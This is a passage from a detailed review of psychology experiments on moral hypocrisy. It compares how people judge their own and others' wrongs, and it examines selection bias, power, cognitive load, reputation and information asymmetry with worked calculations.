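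The Association's wording also suggests that the participants who judged another person would themselves do whichever task that person assigned them. Someone who expects 20 minutes of logic problems because of a stranger's choice has a grievance that an ordinary onlooker lacks. This should have lowered the ratings of other people and widened the gap, which makes the absence of a gap more striking.

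The replication makes a gap as large as the one in 2007 hard to believe, at least for this procedure and a saving of 12 minutes. But finding no difference in groups of about 150 is compatible with a small true gap, with a d of perhaps 0.2, and the gap could be larger where people have more to gain.

### The people who refuse the easy task

Robertson and colleagues could exclude the choosers who acted altruistically, but not the observers who would have done the same. This difference alone can produce a gap between the two groups' judgments.

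Suppose that 100 people rate someone else's selfish choice on the seven-point fairness scale, and that another 100 people of the same mix have the choice themselves. Among the choosers, 88 take the easy task and rate their act, and the researcher excludes the other 12. Suppose also that nobody has a double standard. People who would take the easy task rate the act 3.5 whoever does it, and people who would refuse it rate it 1.5 whoever does it. Then

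mean rating of one's own act = 3.5

mean rating of the other's act = (88 × 3.5 + 12 × 1.5) / 100 = 326 / 100 = 3.26

People in the example seem to be 0.24 points more lenient towards themselves, although each of them applies the same standard to everybody. This false gap equals the share of people who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two kinds of rating, here 0.12 × 2 = 0.24. If 40% refused, the same two-point difference would produce a false gap of 0.8, nearly as large as the whole effect that Jones reports for 2007.

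Keeping the altruists in would widen the apparent gap. They would be rating a generous act and might give it 6.5. The average self-rating would then be (88 × 3.5 + 12 × 6.5) / 100 = 3.86, and the gap would grow from 0.24 to 0.60. People who use a randomiser and win the easy task cause a similar problem, because they acted fairly and can reasonably say so. If the replication offered a random device, as the original did, excluding only those who took the harder task would leave these people in the group counted as selfish.

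A researcher can correct for the worst case without collecting new data. If 12% of the choosers refused the easy task, she also drops the harshest 12% of the observers' ratings. In the example, this removes the 12 people who gave a 1.5, the observers' average rises to 3.5, and the gap disappears. In large samples, a gap that remains after this correction cannot come from excluding the choosers who refused.

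Applying the correction to the rounded means from 2007 leaves most of the gap in place. The 19 observers gave an average rating of 3, for a total of 57 points. If two of them would have refused the easy task, and both gave the lowest possible rating of 1, the other 17 gave 55 points, an average of 3.24. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.76. For selection to explain the whole gap, about six of the 19 observers would have to be people who would refuse the easy task, and all six would have to give a 1. If 12% of people refuse, a group of 19 has about a 2% chance of including six or more of them. The small size of the groups is a much more serious problem for the 2007 result than selection.

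For the replication, the direction of the selection bias matters more than its size. People who refuse to take advantage of a stranger probably disapprove of those who do. In that case, selection would tend to create a gap between ratings of oneself and of others, yet Robertson and colleagues failed to find one. But people who refuse the easy task might instead rate selfish people more kindly than others do. Selection would then shrink the gap and could hide a real double standard. Asking those who refused the easy task to rate someone else's selfish choice would show which way the bias runs.

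Having each person judge both himself and someone else, as Sun and colleagues did for imagined acts, removes the problem. Researchers could also give everyone the choice, keep only those who take the easy task, and randomly assign them to rate either their own act or a stranger's identical one. Both averages would then come from people who had behaved selfishly. But a participant who has just taken the easy task can hardly condemn a stranger for doing the same without condemning himself, so he may go easy on the stranger. Valdesolo and DeSteno's observers had not yet done anything themselves, so they could judge the stranger harshly without this conflict.

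## When people judge themselves more leniently, equally or more harshly

Valdesolo and DeSteno found their one-point gap among people who had actually taken the easier task. Many later experiments instead ask people to imagine a wrong act, which makes it easy to vary who commits it and the judge's state of mind. In these experiments, people often judge themselves more leniently than others, but sometimes they judge both equally or judge themselves more harshly.

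### The same story about "you" and about someone else

In the scenario method, researchers write a short story about a tempting wrong and change only its main character. Weiss and Burgmer (2021), in *Other-serving double standards*, used six stories from earlier research on hypocrisy. In one, you work from home for a company that pays by the hour and cannot check the hours you report. The company is doing well, you are struggling to pay the rent, and you think about reporting a few more hours than you worked. In others, you consider keeping the extra change a cashier gives you by mistake, or speeding to get to an appointment. Other participants read the same stories about somebody else. All participants rated how acceptable the act would be, from 1 ("not at all acceptable") to 9 ("completely acceptable"). Higher ratings mean milder judgments, so the gap here is the rating of one's own act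 minus the rating of the other person's.

This method avoids the selection problem in experiments with real choices. People are randomly assigned to read about "you" or someone else, so those who would never pad their hours are about equally common in both groups. Both groups also read the same excuses, whereas the observers in 2007 knew nothing about the confederate's reasons. But the wrongs are imagined, and the question "How acceptable would you find it for you to report a few more hours?" may lead some people to say whether they would do it rather than whether it is acceptable.

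### Strangers, friends and partners

In their first study, Weiss and Burgmer randomly assigned British participants to judge the six acts as their own, as a close friend's or as a stranger's. Those in the friend condition first typed in the name of a real friend. The researchers analysed 452 people, about 150 per condition. The average acceptability ratings were

- 3.94 for one's own acts
- 4.75 for a friend's acts
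- 3.81 for a stranger's acts

Participants were 0.81 points more lenient toward a friend than toward themselves (d = 0.50). This is hypercrisy, but the name is a little misleading here because it suggests that people were hard on themselves. They rated their own acts almost exactly as they rated a stranger's, and were nearly a full point more lenient toward a friend than toward a stranger.

The difference between judgments of self and stranger was 0.13 points (d of about 0.08), which could easily be chance. With 150 people per condition, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.31. At least for these stories and participants, the result rules out a gap as large as the d of 0.49 that Sun and colleagues reported for imagined transgressions, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

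Weiss and Burgmer remark that few studies have shown the classic gap in a "neutral" condition, meaning one in which researchers have not first made participants feel powerful, angry or distrustful. This differs from a neutral baseline, in which participants judge an act without being told who did it. Weiss and Burgmer cite only the two experiments by Valdesolo and DeSteno and one by Polman and Ruttan from 2012. If they are right, much of the evidence that people go easy on themselves comes from people whom researchers had first put into a particular state of mind.

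The other two studies were about wrongs between people who are close, such as inventing a headache to get out of meeting a friend, or secretly returning a carefully chosen gift. In the second study, 307 German students rated their friends' wrongs 4.58 and their own 3.17. The paper gives a d of 0.54, which must be a mistake, because a difference of 1.41 points with standard deviations of 1.06 and 1.12 gives a d of about 1.3. In the third, 260 Americans rated their partners' wrongs 3.34 and their own 2.73 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.61).

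These two gaps are harder to interpret because the victim changes along with the wrongdoer. A student who judges her friend's invented headache is the one stood up, while a student who judges her own has stood up her friend. She may think that people can forgive wrongs against themselves but shouldn't excuse wrongs they do to others, which is a coherent moral view and not obviously a double standard. The British study avoids this problem because its stories had outside victims, and its d was the smallest of the three.

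Weiss and Burgmer also measured how far people saw their relationship as zero-sum, meaning that one person can get what he wants only at the other's expense. People who saw it this way were more lenient about their own wrongs, and the gap shrank. Among the students it shrank by 0.35 points for each point on the seven-point zero-sum scale. Their average score was 1.96, so the gap would disappear at about

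1.96 + 1.41 / 0.35 ≈ 6.0

Scores that high must be very rare, since the standard deviation was only 0.88. The same calculation for romantic partners gives about 4.7, roughly two standard deviations above the average. So people who see their relationship as a contest are less hypercritical, but few of them would favour themselves.

Weiss and Burgmer suggest that being lenient toward loved ones keeps small wrongs from escalating, while being strict with oneself builds trust. They also note that this leniency can be dangerous, since women who suffer domestic violence often excuse their partner's behaviour. People may not judge a partner more leniently than themselves when the betrayal is serious. Weiss and Burgmer cite research in which people took ambiguous behaviour, such as flirting online, as stronger evidence of infidelity in a partner than in themselves, and other research in which former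 partners blamed each other more than themselves for the separation.

### Power and the discovery of hypercrisy

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) introduced the word "hypercrisy" in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, after an unexpected result. They had predicted that feeling powerful would make people stricter with others and more lenient with themselves. In their first experiment, half of the 61 Dutch students recalled a time when they had power and half a time when they lacked it. Some judged whether it was acceptable to over-report travel expenses. Others rolled dice in private to decide how many lottery tickets they would receive, and could lie about the result. Students who recalled having power were somewhat stricter about the expenses (p = .08) and claimed more tickets (p = .04). Because different students did the two tasks, and the tasks involved different acts, the experiment cannot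 measure the gap between how people judge themselves and how they judge others.

The next three experiments, with 172 students in total, used the scenario method. Each made participants feel powerful or powerless, then asked them to judge an offence that was either their own or other people's. In one, students played a prime minister or a civil servant and judged speeding. In another, they recalled having or lacking power and judged leaving extra wages off a tax return. In the last, they solved a word puzzle containing words about power or powerlessness and judged keeping an abandoned stolen bike. The table gives average acceptability on a nine-point scale.

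| Offence | Power | Own act | Others' act | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | High | 7.63 | 6.33 | +1.30 |
| Speeding | Low | 7.23 | 7.33 | −0.10 |
| Tax dodging | High | 7.57 | 6.63 | +0.94 |
| Tax dodging | Low | 6.84 | 7.70 | −0.86 |
| Keeping a stolen bike | High | 4.43 | 2.93 | +1.50 |
| Keeping a stolen bike | Low | 3.16 | 4.70 | −1.54 |

The powerful were more lenient toward themselves in all three experiments, though for the bike the gap was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = .06). The powerless were harder on themselves in two of the three. In a fifth experiment, with 105 students, those who recalled power they felt they deserved rated their own theft of the bike 1.81 points more acceptable than other people's (p = .06), while those who recalled power they felt they did not deserve rated it 2.13 points less acceptable (p = .01). Lammers and colleagues concluded that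 power produces hypocrisy because it makes people feel entitled.

They also argued that people tend towards hypocrisy by default, so powerlessness must overcome this tendency before it can produce hypercrisy. Their experiments can't show this, because every participant was made to feel either powerful or powerless and there was no control group. Averaged over the three offences, the gap was +1.25 for the powerful and −0.83 for the powerless. The midpoint is about +0.2, close to the +0.13 that Weiss and Burgmer found between self and stranger. Ordinary people need not fall at the midpoint, but nothing in these data suggests that they are much more hypocritical than that.

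The groups were also very small. The speeding and bike experiments had 42 students each, or about ten per condition, and comparing groups of that size reliably detects only effects of about d = 1.25 or more. The accepted manuscript also gives inconsistent sample sizes, since those implied by its table add up to 172 but those implied by its text do not. Pooling the three experiments gives firmer results, with p < .001 for the leniency of the powerful and p = .02 for the self-criticism of the powerless, but the sizes of the individual gaps are still very uncertain.

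### Did Stapel's fraud affect these experiments?

Diederik Stapel, the second author, fabricated data on a large scale. Committees for the three Dutch universities where he had worked investigated him. Levelt, who chaired one of them, wrote that they had analysed all 137 of his publications, so they must have examined the hypocrisy paper. They found 55 publications to be fraudulent and serious evidence of fraud in another 10. The fact that they examined the paper is not very reassuring by itself, because he wrote it at Tilburg. In an interim count in Univers' *Stapel fraud-meter continues to rise*, only 15 of the 41 Tilburg studies examined by then showed no fraud.

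Who collected the data matters most. According to Scientific American, Stapel sometimes gave colleagues data that he claimed to have collected earlier and that exactly matched what they needed, so an honest co-author could publish fabricated results. Lammers, the first author, said this had not happened to him. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) quotes a statement on his university page that he had collected all the data in the papers listed there, or personally overseen its collection. He left off one article because he was unsure about it. Univers compared the page with Stapel's publications and found that the missing article was one about power and income, not the one discussed here. Lammers took the statement down soon afterwards.

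Lammers has also reportedly said that the committee cleared the hypocrisy paper. This is plausible, but as an author he has an interest in the paper being cleared. The tiny groups are a more serious weakness than any remaining doubt about fabrication.

### Emotions, distrust and distance

Other states of mind also change the gap between how people judge themselves and others, according to research that Weiss and Burgmer summarise without giving figures. They cite a 2012 paper in which Lammers found that people view their own wrongs more favourably when they think about a situation abstractly than when they think about it concretely. In Polman and Ruttan's 2012 experiments on anger, guilt and envy, guilt removed the double standard and envy reversed it. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work linking anger to power and to a greater readiness to judge others, so one would expect anger to widen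 the gap.

In a 2018 paper, Weiss, Burgmer and Mussweiler reported that distrust makes people apply different standards to themselves and others. When they made participants feel trusting instead, some became harder on themselves than on a stranger, but not consistently. The effect of distrust fits the later finding about zero-sum relationships, since someone who expects others to exploit him has a reason to allow himself more.

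High stakes can also close the gap between how people judge themselves and others. *Seemingly Moral, But Isn't* (Pu, Liu and Jiao, 2026) cites three studies by Wang and colleagues from the COVID-19 pandemic, with 2,180 participants in the United States and China. People generally demanded stricter quarantine from others than from themselves. The difference disappeared when they felt seriously threatened by the disease, because they demanded more of themselves while their demands on others stayed just as strict.

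### People who describe themselves as moral

In *Being good to look good*, Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2022) proposed that whether people who care a great deal about morality are even-handed depends on why they care. Someone who describes himself as moral partly to look good gains from condemning others, which requires little sacrifice, and loses by holding himself to the same standard.

Dong and colleagues' largest study used a survey of 34,323 Europeans, but it did not compare how people judged themselves with how they judged others. Respondents said how wrong certain economic offences were and how often they had committed them. Those who valued kindness and fairness condemned the offences more and reported committing fewer of them. The link with condemnation was slightly stronger among those who also valued status and achievement (a slope of 0.10 against 0.07). Dong and colleagues suggest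 that some respondents under-reported their offences to look good to the interviewer, but the simpler explanation is that they behaved better.

The second study is better evidence. Dong and colleagues randomly assigned 198 people in the Netherlands, mostly students, to judge four workplace wrongs as their own or a co-worker's. They also measured how much participants minded injustice and how much they adjusted their behaviour to win approval. Among participants who adjusted a lot, those who minded injustice more blamed the co-worker more but did not blame themselves more. Among those who adjusted little, people who minded injustice more blamed themselves more and showed no clear difference in how they judged the co-worker.

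In the third study, 201 Americans divided $10 with a stranger, choosing between an even split and keeping $8, while 100 others judged both choices. People who kept $8 found this more acceptable than the observers did. The size of the difference is unclear, because the published coefficient (−0.47) lies outside its own confidence interval (−0.36 to −0.07). Observers who said that being moral was central to who they are condemned the selfish choice more, but among people who had made that choice, the importance they placed on being moral made no difference to their judgment.

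Selection could produce this apparent hypocrisy, because only 69 of the 201 kept $8. If people who would split the money evenly rate keeping $8 one point lower than people who would keep it, selection alone creates a gap of 0.66 points. Selection can also explain why moral self-descriptions made no difference among those who kept $8. People who care about morality and think keeping $8 is wrong mostly don't keep it, so those who care about morality and do keep it probably think it is fine, and they may well say the same about a stranger.

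Pu and colleagues found a simpler pattern in two studies in China, with participants judging themselves more leniently than others. In one, 885 people rated three wrongs as more acceptable when they imagined committing them than when someone else did, and the gap was wider among those for whom being moral was central to their self-image. In the other, 660 people copied out nine words, either moral traits or neutral words, and wrote about themselves using some of them. The gap appeared in both groups and was wider after the moral words. The neutral words were meant to have no effect, so that group showed the gap under ordinary conditions, which Weiss and Burgmer had found to be rare. The sample was also much larger than in the 2007 experiment.

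A third study had 344 people with a strong moral self-image recall their own past wrongs. Some did so to improve themselves, some to feel better about themselves, and some formed a control group. They then decided how much of 15 yuan to take, either for themselves or for someone else, with the rest going to charity. Those thinking about self-improvement took about as much for others as for themselves, while the other groups took more for themselves. Pu and colleagues conclude that the wish to improve suppresses the double standard. But taking more money for oneself than for a stranger is ordinary selfishness, and nobody in this study judged an act. With only about 57 people per condition, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

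### The results side by side

Weiss and Burgmer cite no meta-analysis, which would pool many studies into a single estimate, of the self–other gap. Without one, the best available guide to the gap's ordinary size is individual results, which differ in scale, culture and quality. Dong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 111 studies on a related question, which found that describing oneself as moral has only a small relation to behaving morally.

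In the table, a plus sign again marks leniency toward oneself. Weiss and Burgmer describe the effects of abstraction, distrust, guilt and envy only in words, so those rows have no effect size or sample.

| Condition | Direction of the gap | Size | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real choice of the easy task, compared with a stranger | Lenient to self | about +1 on a 7-point scale | 76 in four groups | Valdesolo and DeSteno |
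| Real choice of the easy task, compared with an out-group member (minimal groups) | None found | not significant | 610 | Robertson and colleagues |
| Imagined wrong, compared with a stranger | None found | +0.13 on a 9-point scale (d ≈ 0.08) | 452 in three groups | Weiss and Burgmer |
| Imagined wrong, compared with a close friend | Harder on self | −0.81 on a 9-point scale (d = 0.50) | same 452 | Weiss and Burgmer |
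| Friends wronging each other | Harder on self | −1.41 on a 9-point scale (d ≈ 1.3) | 307 | Weiss and Burgmer |
| Partners wronging each other | Harder on self | −0.61 on a 7-point scale (d = 0.61) | 260 | Weiss and Burgmer |
| Feeling powerful | Lenient to self | +0.94 to +1.50 on a 9-point scale | 172 in three experiments | Lammers and colleagues |
| Feeling powerless | None in one experiment, harder on self in two | −0.10 to −1.54 on a 9-point scale | same 172 | Lammers and colleagues |
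| Feeling undeservedly powerful | Harder on self | −2.13 on a 9-point scale | 105 in eight groups | Lammers and colleagues |
| Thinking abstractly, or feeling distrust | Lenient to self | — | — | Weiss and Burgmer |
| Guilt | None | — | — | Weiss and Burgmer |
| Envy | Harder on self | — | — | Weiss and Burgmer |
| Quarantine rules, low perceived threat | Lenient to self | gap closed when the threat felt high | 2,180 in three studies | Pu and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues |
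| Keeping $8 of $10 | Lenient to self | unclear, and open to selection | 169 | Dong and colleagues |
| Strong moral self-image | Lenient to self | wider than with a weak one | 885 | Pu and colleagues |
| After copying moral words | Lenient to self | wider than after neutral words | 660 | Pu and colleagues |

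## Self-serving explanations of the gap: excuses, self-image and reputation

An obvious explanation for why people judge their own wrongs more mildly than other people's is that they are protecting their self-image or reputation. In the best-known version, people first see their act as wrong, just as they would if someone else had done it, and then reason their way to a milder view. If this is right, leniency toward oneself is evidence that a person recognizes the norm, because they must have judged the act wrong before excusing it.

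### Judging an act while remembering seven digits

Valdesolo and DeSteno tested this idea in 2008 by taking away some of the mental capacity people would need to make excuses. They largely reused their 2007 procedure, with an easy task, a tedious one and the option of letting a computer assign them at random. According to *working to ignore our vice*, the instructions mentioned that some people consider an equal chance the fairest method. Begley reports in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* that 87 of 94 people took the easy task.

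As before, the selfish participants rated their own fairness and other participants rated a confederate's. But this time some people had to remember seven digits as they answered, a burden psychologists call cognitive load. The digits occupy working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, so they should hamper deliberate reasoning more than immediate reactions.

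People with no digits to remember rated their own choice 4.5 on average and the other person's 3.1, on a scale where 7 meant "extremely fairly". Among people who had to remember digits, this 1.4-point gap disappeared. News@Northeastern's *Moral Hypocrisy is Deliberative, Finds Northeastern University Researcher* (2008) quotes Valdesolo as saying that people under this mental load judged their own act to be as unfair as the same act by someone else.

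Begley writes that each participant rated both themselves and another person, but the other two accounts say that separate groups gave the two ratings, as in the 2007 study. This matters because a distracted person who gives both ratings may repeat the first.

It is uncertain whether the gap vanished under load or only shrank. If the 87 selfish participants were split evenly, about 43 were under load and 43 were not. If the groups of observers were as large, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the margin of error for the gap under load would be about plus or minus 0.55 points. A remaining gap of half a point would then have gone undetected more often than not.

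### Which reaction came first?

*Working to ignore our vice* sets out two ways people might come to excuse themselves. They may automatically see whatever they do as acceptable and look for reasons only afterwards. Or they may first see their own act as they would see anyone's, and then need mental effort to see themselves as innocent. If leniency is automatic, cognitive load should leave the gap in place. If it takes effort, load should remove the gap, as it did. DeSteno concluded that people have a basic negative response to unfairness, whoever commits it.

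This conclusion assumes that the digits stopped people from making excuses and changed nothing else. But load could also have blunted all the judgments. Distracted people may drift toward the middle of the scale, and if everyone had ended up at 4, the gap would have vanished without anyone recognising anything. The two explanations predict different averages:

| | Own act | Other person's act |
|---|---|---|
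| Without load | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Under load, if it only stops excuses | about 3.1 | about 3.1 |
| Under load, if it blunts everything | about 4 | about 4 |

Begley does not give the averages under load, which would decide between the two accounts. Valdesolo's remark fits the excuse account better, but it would also be literally true if both averages were 4.

Cognitive load could also have added random error to the answers, which would make a difference between averages harder to detect without shifting the averages themselves. This is unlikely to explain the 2008 result. Picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random gives a standard deviation of 2, and even with that much scatter, a study with groups of 43 would detect a 1.4-point gap about nine times in ten.

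A more serious limitation is that participants carried the load while they rated the act, after they had already made their choice. At best, then, the experiment shows that a person's first judgment of his own act, when asked for it, is as harsh as his judgment of a stranger's. It does not show that he judged the act that way when he took the easy task. He had probably at least read about the norm, because the instructions had mentioned fairness beforehand, but reading that "some people" favour an equal chance is a weak form of recognition.

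Other psychologists have proposed the opposite order. *On the possibility of intuitive and deliberative processes working in parallel* cites two arguments from 2004. Moore and Loewenstein argued that self-interest is automatic while attention to fairness usually takes thought, and Epley and Caruso argued that people see things from their own point of view first and correct for this only if they have the time and attention. On this view, cognitive load should make people more lenient toward themselves, since it prevents the correction. The 2008 result is evidence against this view of verdicts. It is weaker evidence about choices, where a person can immediately both want the easy task and see that taking it is unfair.

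Experiments on how mental load affects behavior give mixed results. *morality in the time of cognitive famine* (2022) describes two experiments in which people played games while keeping information in working memory. The load made them less cooperative but did not seem to affect how much they cheated.

### Later tests of load, tiredness and mood

The most detailed later test, by Sun and colleagues in December 2025, only partly agrees with the 2008 result. In their first study, with 150 Chinese students, the control group showed the 0.495-point gap already described, while those who had to remember a hard string of characters showed a gap of 0.030.

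If load had made answers noisier, the gap would have varied more from person to person, but its standard deviation was lower under load (0.212) than in the control group (0.321). Load could still have blunted the students' judgments. Each student gave both judgments, so distracted students who gave much the same answer to every question would also have gaps near zero, with little variation.

A third group first did a Stroop task, naming the colour a word is printed in and ignoring the colour it spells. Psychologists use the task to tire people's self-control, which they call ego depletion. Depletion should also leave people less able to invent excuses, yet this group's gap was 1.005, twice the control group's. Sun and colleagues cite similar earlier results, in which load reduced the double standard (Li and colleagues, 2021) but depletion increased hypocrisy (Du and colleagues, 2019).

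Sun and colleagues explain the difference by saying that load uses up the capacity for making excuses, whereas depletion weakens the self-control that normally restrains hypocrisy. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because tired people should show less hypocrisy if producing it takes effort, and distracted people should arguably show more if suppressing it takes effort. The evidence for ego depletion is also weak, since large replications by many laboratories have found small effects or none.

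Their second study, with 208 students, added mood. Half looked at pictures of landscapes and household objects, and half at frightening or bloody scenes. These were the average gaps:

| Mood | Control | Load | Depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.550 | 0.007 | 0.836 |
| Negative | 0.985 | 1.236 | 1.407 |

In a neutral mood, cognitive load again removed the gap. In a negative mood it widened the gap, and the difference from the control group was modest but statistically significant (p = .031). The excuse account does not predict this widening. Sun and colleagues suggest that a bad mood brings deliberate reasoning back, or that two conflicting intuitions trigger it, but acknowledge that they inferred these mechanisms without testing them. The exception could matter a good deal outside the laboratory, because people who have wronged somebody often feel bad about it.

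The third study measured the word–deed gap. Students could assign a picture game and a set of mathematics problems directly or use a random draw, which the researchers had programmed to give them the mathematics every time. Among students in a neutral mood who used the draw, 12 of 25 in the control group (48%) took the picture game anyway, compared with 3 of 28 (11%) under load and 20 of 27 (74%) after the Stroop task. In a negative mood, about 80% cheated in all three groups.

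The screen displayed the assigned task, and students then had to report their final task number. A student busy remembering f594jn8 may have just copied the number on the screen. The low rate of cheating under load is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that cheating requires an excuse and that excuses require thought.

Sun and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the effects unusually large, and call for preregistered replications. More than one laboratory has now found the effect of cognitive load in a neutral mood, so it is probably real, at least for students. The claim that people condemn themselves first and excuse themselves afterwards explains that effect, but not the results for tiredness and bad mood.

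### What an excuse can consist of

If people do reason their way to a milder verdict, they seldom have to invent facts. Effron, Epstude and Roese argued in 2024 that people often rely on counterfactuals, which are imagined alternatives to what happened. Someone who took the easy task can reflect that he could also have lied about a coin flip, which makes his choice look honest by comparison. When a stranger takes the easy task, the same person can compare the act with a fair draw, which makes it look selfish. Both comparisons are accurate, but the choice of which one to make is motivated.

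According to Lin and Miller, people who lose an optional coin flip also rely on the thought that they could have skipped it. But when an act has been judged leniently, one can almost always find some alternative that makes it look good. A convincing test therefore has to fix the alternative in advance, for example by having people imagine the same worse act before they rate either themselves or a stranger. If imagining it softened only their judgments of themselves, that would suggest motivated reasoning.

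### Looking good to others

A person may also want to persuade an audience. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online studies with 1,151 people to separate what people do publicly from what they do in private. Participants divided two arithmetic tasks, one taking five minutes and the other twenty, between themselves and an anonymous partner. The researchers could see whether participants openly took the short task, gave it to their partner or chose a randomiser. In the first and third studies the randomiser was the participant's own coin, so nobody else could check the result.

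In the first study, 68% of those who chose the coin ended up with the short task, as did 69% in the third. These figures are close to the 70% that Defever found with students in a laboratory. If the coins were fair, nearly four in ten of those who lost the toss cheated.

The researchers also made some participants feel morally superior by having them recall someone else's bad behaviour or by giving them false personality test results. These participants were less likely to take the short task openly, especially if they valued being moral, but no less likely to cheat after choosing the randomiser. Dong and colleagues conclude that the wish to feel superior makes people appear more moral but doesn't change how honest they are in private.

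The evidence for the first half is weak in places. In the first study, the effect depended on how much people valued being moral (p = .04), but it was not statistically significant either among those who valued it highly or among those who valued it less. The second half has a selection problem. If feeling superior moves some people from taking the short task openly to flipping a coin, those people are probably more inclined to cheat than the people who would have flipped anyway. The share of flippers who cheat could then stay the same even if the feeling made each person a little more honest.

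Concern for reputation explains the gap between people's words and deeds better than it explains the double standard. Flipping a coin looks fair to an onlooker, but someone who openly takes the easy task and calls this fair may make a worse impression than someone who admits it was selfish. Concern for reputation should therefore sometimes make people judge themselves more harshly, but it gives them a clearer reason to condemn others.

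### Harshness toward others after one's own misconduct

The self–other gap can also grow because people become stricter about others. *The Pot Calling the Kettle Black* (Barkan, Ayal and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies of people who could not easily deny their own misconduct. Participants wrote about something unethical they had done that made them feel guilt, regret or shame, after being told that the page would be shredded. The researchers use the term "ethical dissonance" for the resulting tension between what people did and their need to see themselves as moral.

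In the first study, 141 students recalled a misdeed, a good deed, an ordinary evening or an unpleasant event, then considered a job candidate who hinted that he had gained access to other companies' classified files. Those who had recalled a misdeed rated their likelihood of hiring him at 2.06 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.41 to 3.71 in the other groups. In the second study, students judged how wrong it would be for a friend to give in to temptations such as using a glimpsed password to see the next day's interview questions. Those who had recalled a misdeed judged this more wrong than those who had recalled something ordinary (5.02 against 4.11) and said they were less likely to do such things themselves (2.76 against 3.81).

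The later studies tested other explanations, such as the possibility that thinking about ethics makes anyone stricter. In the fourth study, some people recalled a misdeed by someone close to them or by a person they barely knew. They judged the wrongdoers in two stories less harshly than people who had recalled their own misdeed. Only those who recalled their own blamed the wrongdoing more on personality than on circumstances. In the fifth study, recalling a personal failure, or a lapse such as driving to campus despite believing in green transport, did not make people harsher. The sixth indicated that the harshness appears when people's own misconduct is both hidden and hard to justify, and fades when they can justify it or expect exposure.

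Barkan and colleagues call this distancing and believe it is deliberate. In their third study, people who had recalled a misdeed scored higher on a scale of impression management, which includes claims such as never swearing, but not on a scale of unconscious self-flattery. This is at best indirect evidence that the distancing is deliberate, because people who feel ashamed may claim small virtues to reassure themselves.

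Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, two of the distancing paper's four authors, also co-wrote a 2012 field study that was later retracted over fabricated data. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, has reported evidence of fraud in four of Gino's papers, not including this one. The Many Co-Authors project has a page for declaring who collected the distancing paper's data, *Living #98*, but the page is neither an accusation nor a clearance, since the project covers 138 of Gino's papers and leaves the interpretation to readers. Independent replications would be stronger evidence than six studies by one team.

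Even taken at face value, the studies do not measure a self–other gap, because no participant rated both their own misdeed and the same misdeed by someone else. They show what people do after recognising a wrong, since the instructions asked participants for something that had made them feel guilty. Guilt may also make people stricter with everybody, including themselves. That would fit Polman and Ruttan's finding that guilt removes the double standard.

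### Do people who blame others simply care less?

All these explanations assume that the hypocrite cares about the norm, but he may blame others for breaking a norm he cares little about. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues provide some evidence for this in their 2025 study of people who could earn money by giving a stranger more electric shocks, and who later rated how blameworthy others were for doing the same.

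The same people did a second task, in which they could rest for a small reward or squeeze a handle for a larger one. The required force ranged from 30% to 70% of their maximum. The reward went to them half the time and to another stranger the other half. People who scored higher on hypocritical blame were less willing than others to work for the stranger, but about as willing to work for themselves. When they did choose to work for the stranger, they squeezed less hard, relative to their effort for themselves, than others did.

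Contreras-Huerta and colleagues consider a kinder explanation, that such people hold the principles they blame others for breaking but fail to act on them when doing so is hard. If so, the difference between high and low scorers should perhaps be greatest when helping takes the most effort. The difference appeared mainly when helping took little effort and brought the stranger a good reward, which looks more like indifference. However, few people worked for the stranger at the highest levels of effort, so a difference there would have been hard to detect.

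The guilt these participants reported suggests the opposite, since people who do not care about a norm should not feel guiltier for breaking it. This evidence is less decisive than it seems, because someone who harms others more often has more to feel guilty about and also scores higher on the measure. The measure also combines a person's chance of doing harm with the blame they assign, so someone with a 90% chance who assigns 50 points of blame gets the same score, 45, as someone with a 50% chance who assigns 90. The first may be mostly selfish and the second mostly harsh in judging others, so a link between the score and unwillingness to help cannot show which trait goes with that unwillingness. The researchers did adjust for how willing each person was to harm the stranger, but that willingness hardly correlated with effort on the stranger's behalf (0.10).

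A person can also know a norm without caring about it. He can recognize that people condemn his act, and condemn it in others himself, without feeling that it counts against him. Since he has no verdict on himself to argue away, having to remember seven digits should not reduce his leniency. In the 2008 experiment, and among students in a neutral mood in the 2025 one, the leniency disappeared. Indifference therefore cannot explain most of the gap in those experiments, although it could easily apply to a few people without showing in the average.

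## Explanations from information: what the actor knows and the observer does not

An actor and an observer seldom judge an act on the same evidence. The actor usually knows why he acted, what other people had told him and what else he was dealing with, while the observer may see only the act. They can therefore apply the same standard and reach different verdicts without either of them being biased. The self-serving explanations assume that both have the same evidence, so that only a motive could separate their verdicts.

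### A late report and a waived deadline

Suppose Anna has to file a report by Friday and files it on Monday. On Thursday her manager told her that the deadline no longer applied. Her colleague Ben sees only the original deadline and the date on the report. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, both would give a 5 to filing late without permission and a 1 to filing late with it. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Anna had permission. If he weighs the two possibilities by their probability, he rates her act

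0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

Anna rates it 1. The gap of 3.6 points is more than twice the largest gap Valdesolo and DeSteno found, even though nobody here has a double standard.

The example explains a single disagreement, but experiments report averages over many people, and a difference in information alone need not produce a gap between averages. Suppose 100 employees file late and 10 of them had permission, the share Ben would expect. The 10 rate themselves 1 and the other 90 rate themselves 5, so their average is (10 × 1 + 90 × 5) / 100 = 4.6. Observers who think as Ben does also give 4.6, so the average gap is zero. Ben is too hard on the 10 and slightly too easy on the 90, because he allows for the possibility that each of the 90 had permission, while they know they didn't.

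Private knowledge produces an average gap only if observers also underestimate how often people have good reasons. If 40 of the 100 had permission and observers still assumed that only 10 did, the employees' average would fall to 3.4 and the gap would be 1.2 points, about the size of the one in 2007. The observers' mistake would not serve their own interests.

### Do observers overlook circumstances?

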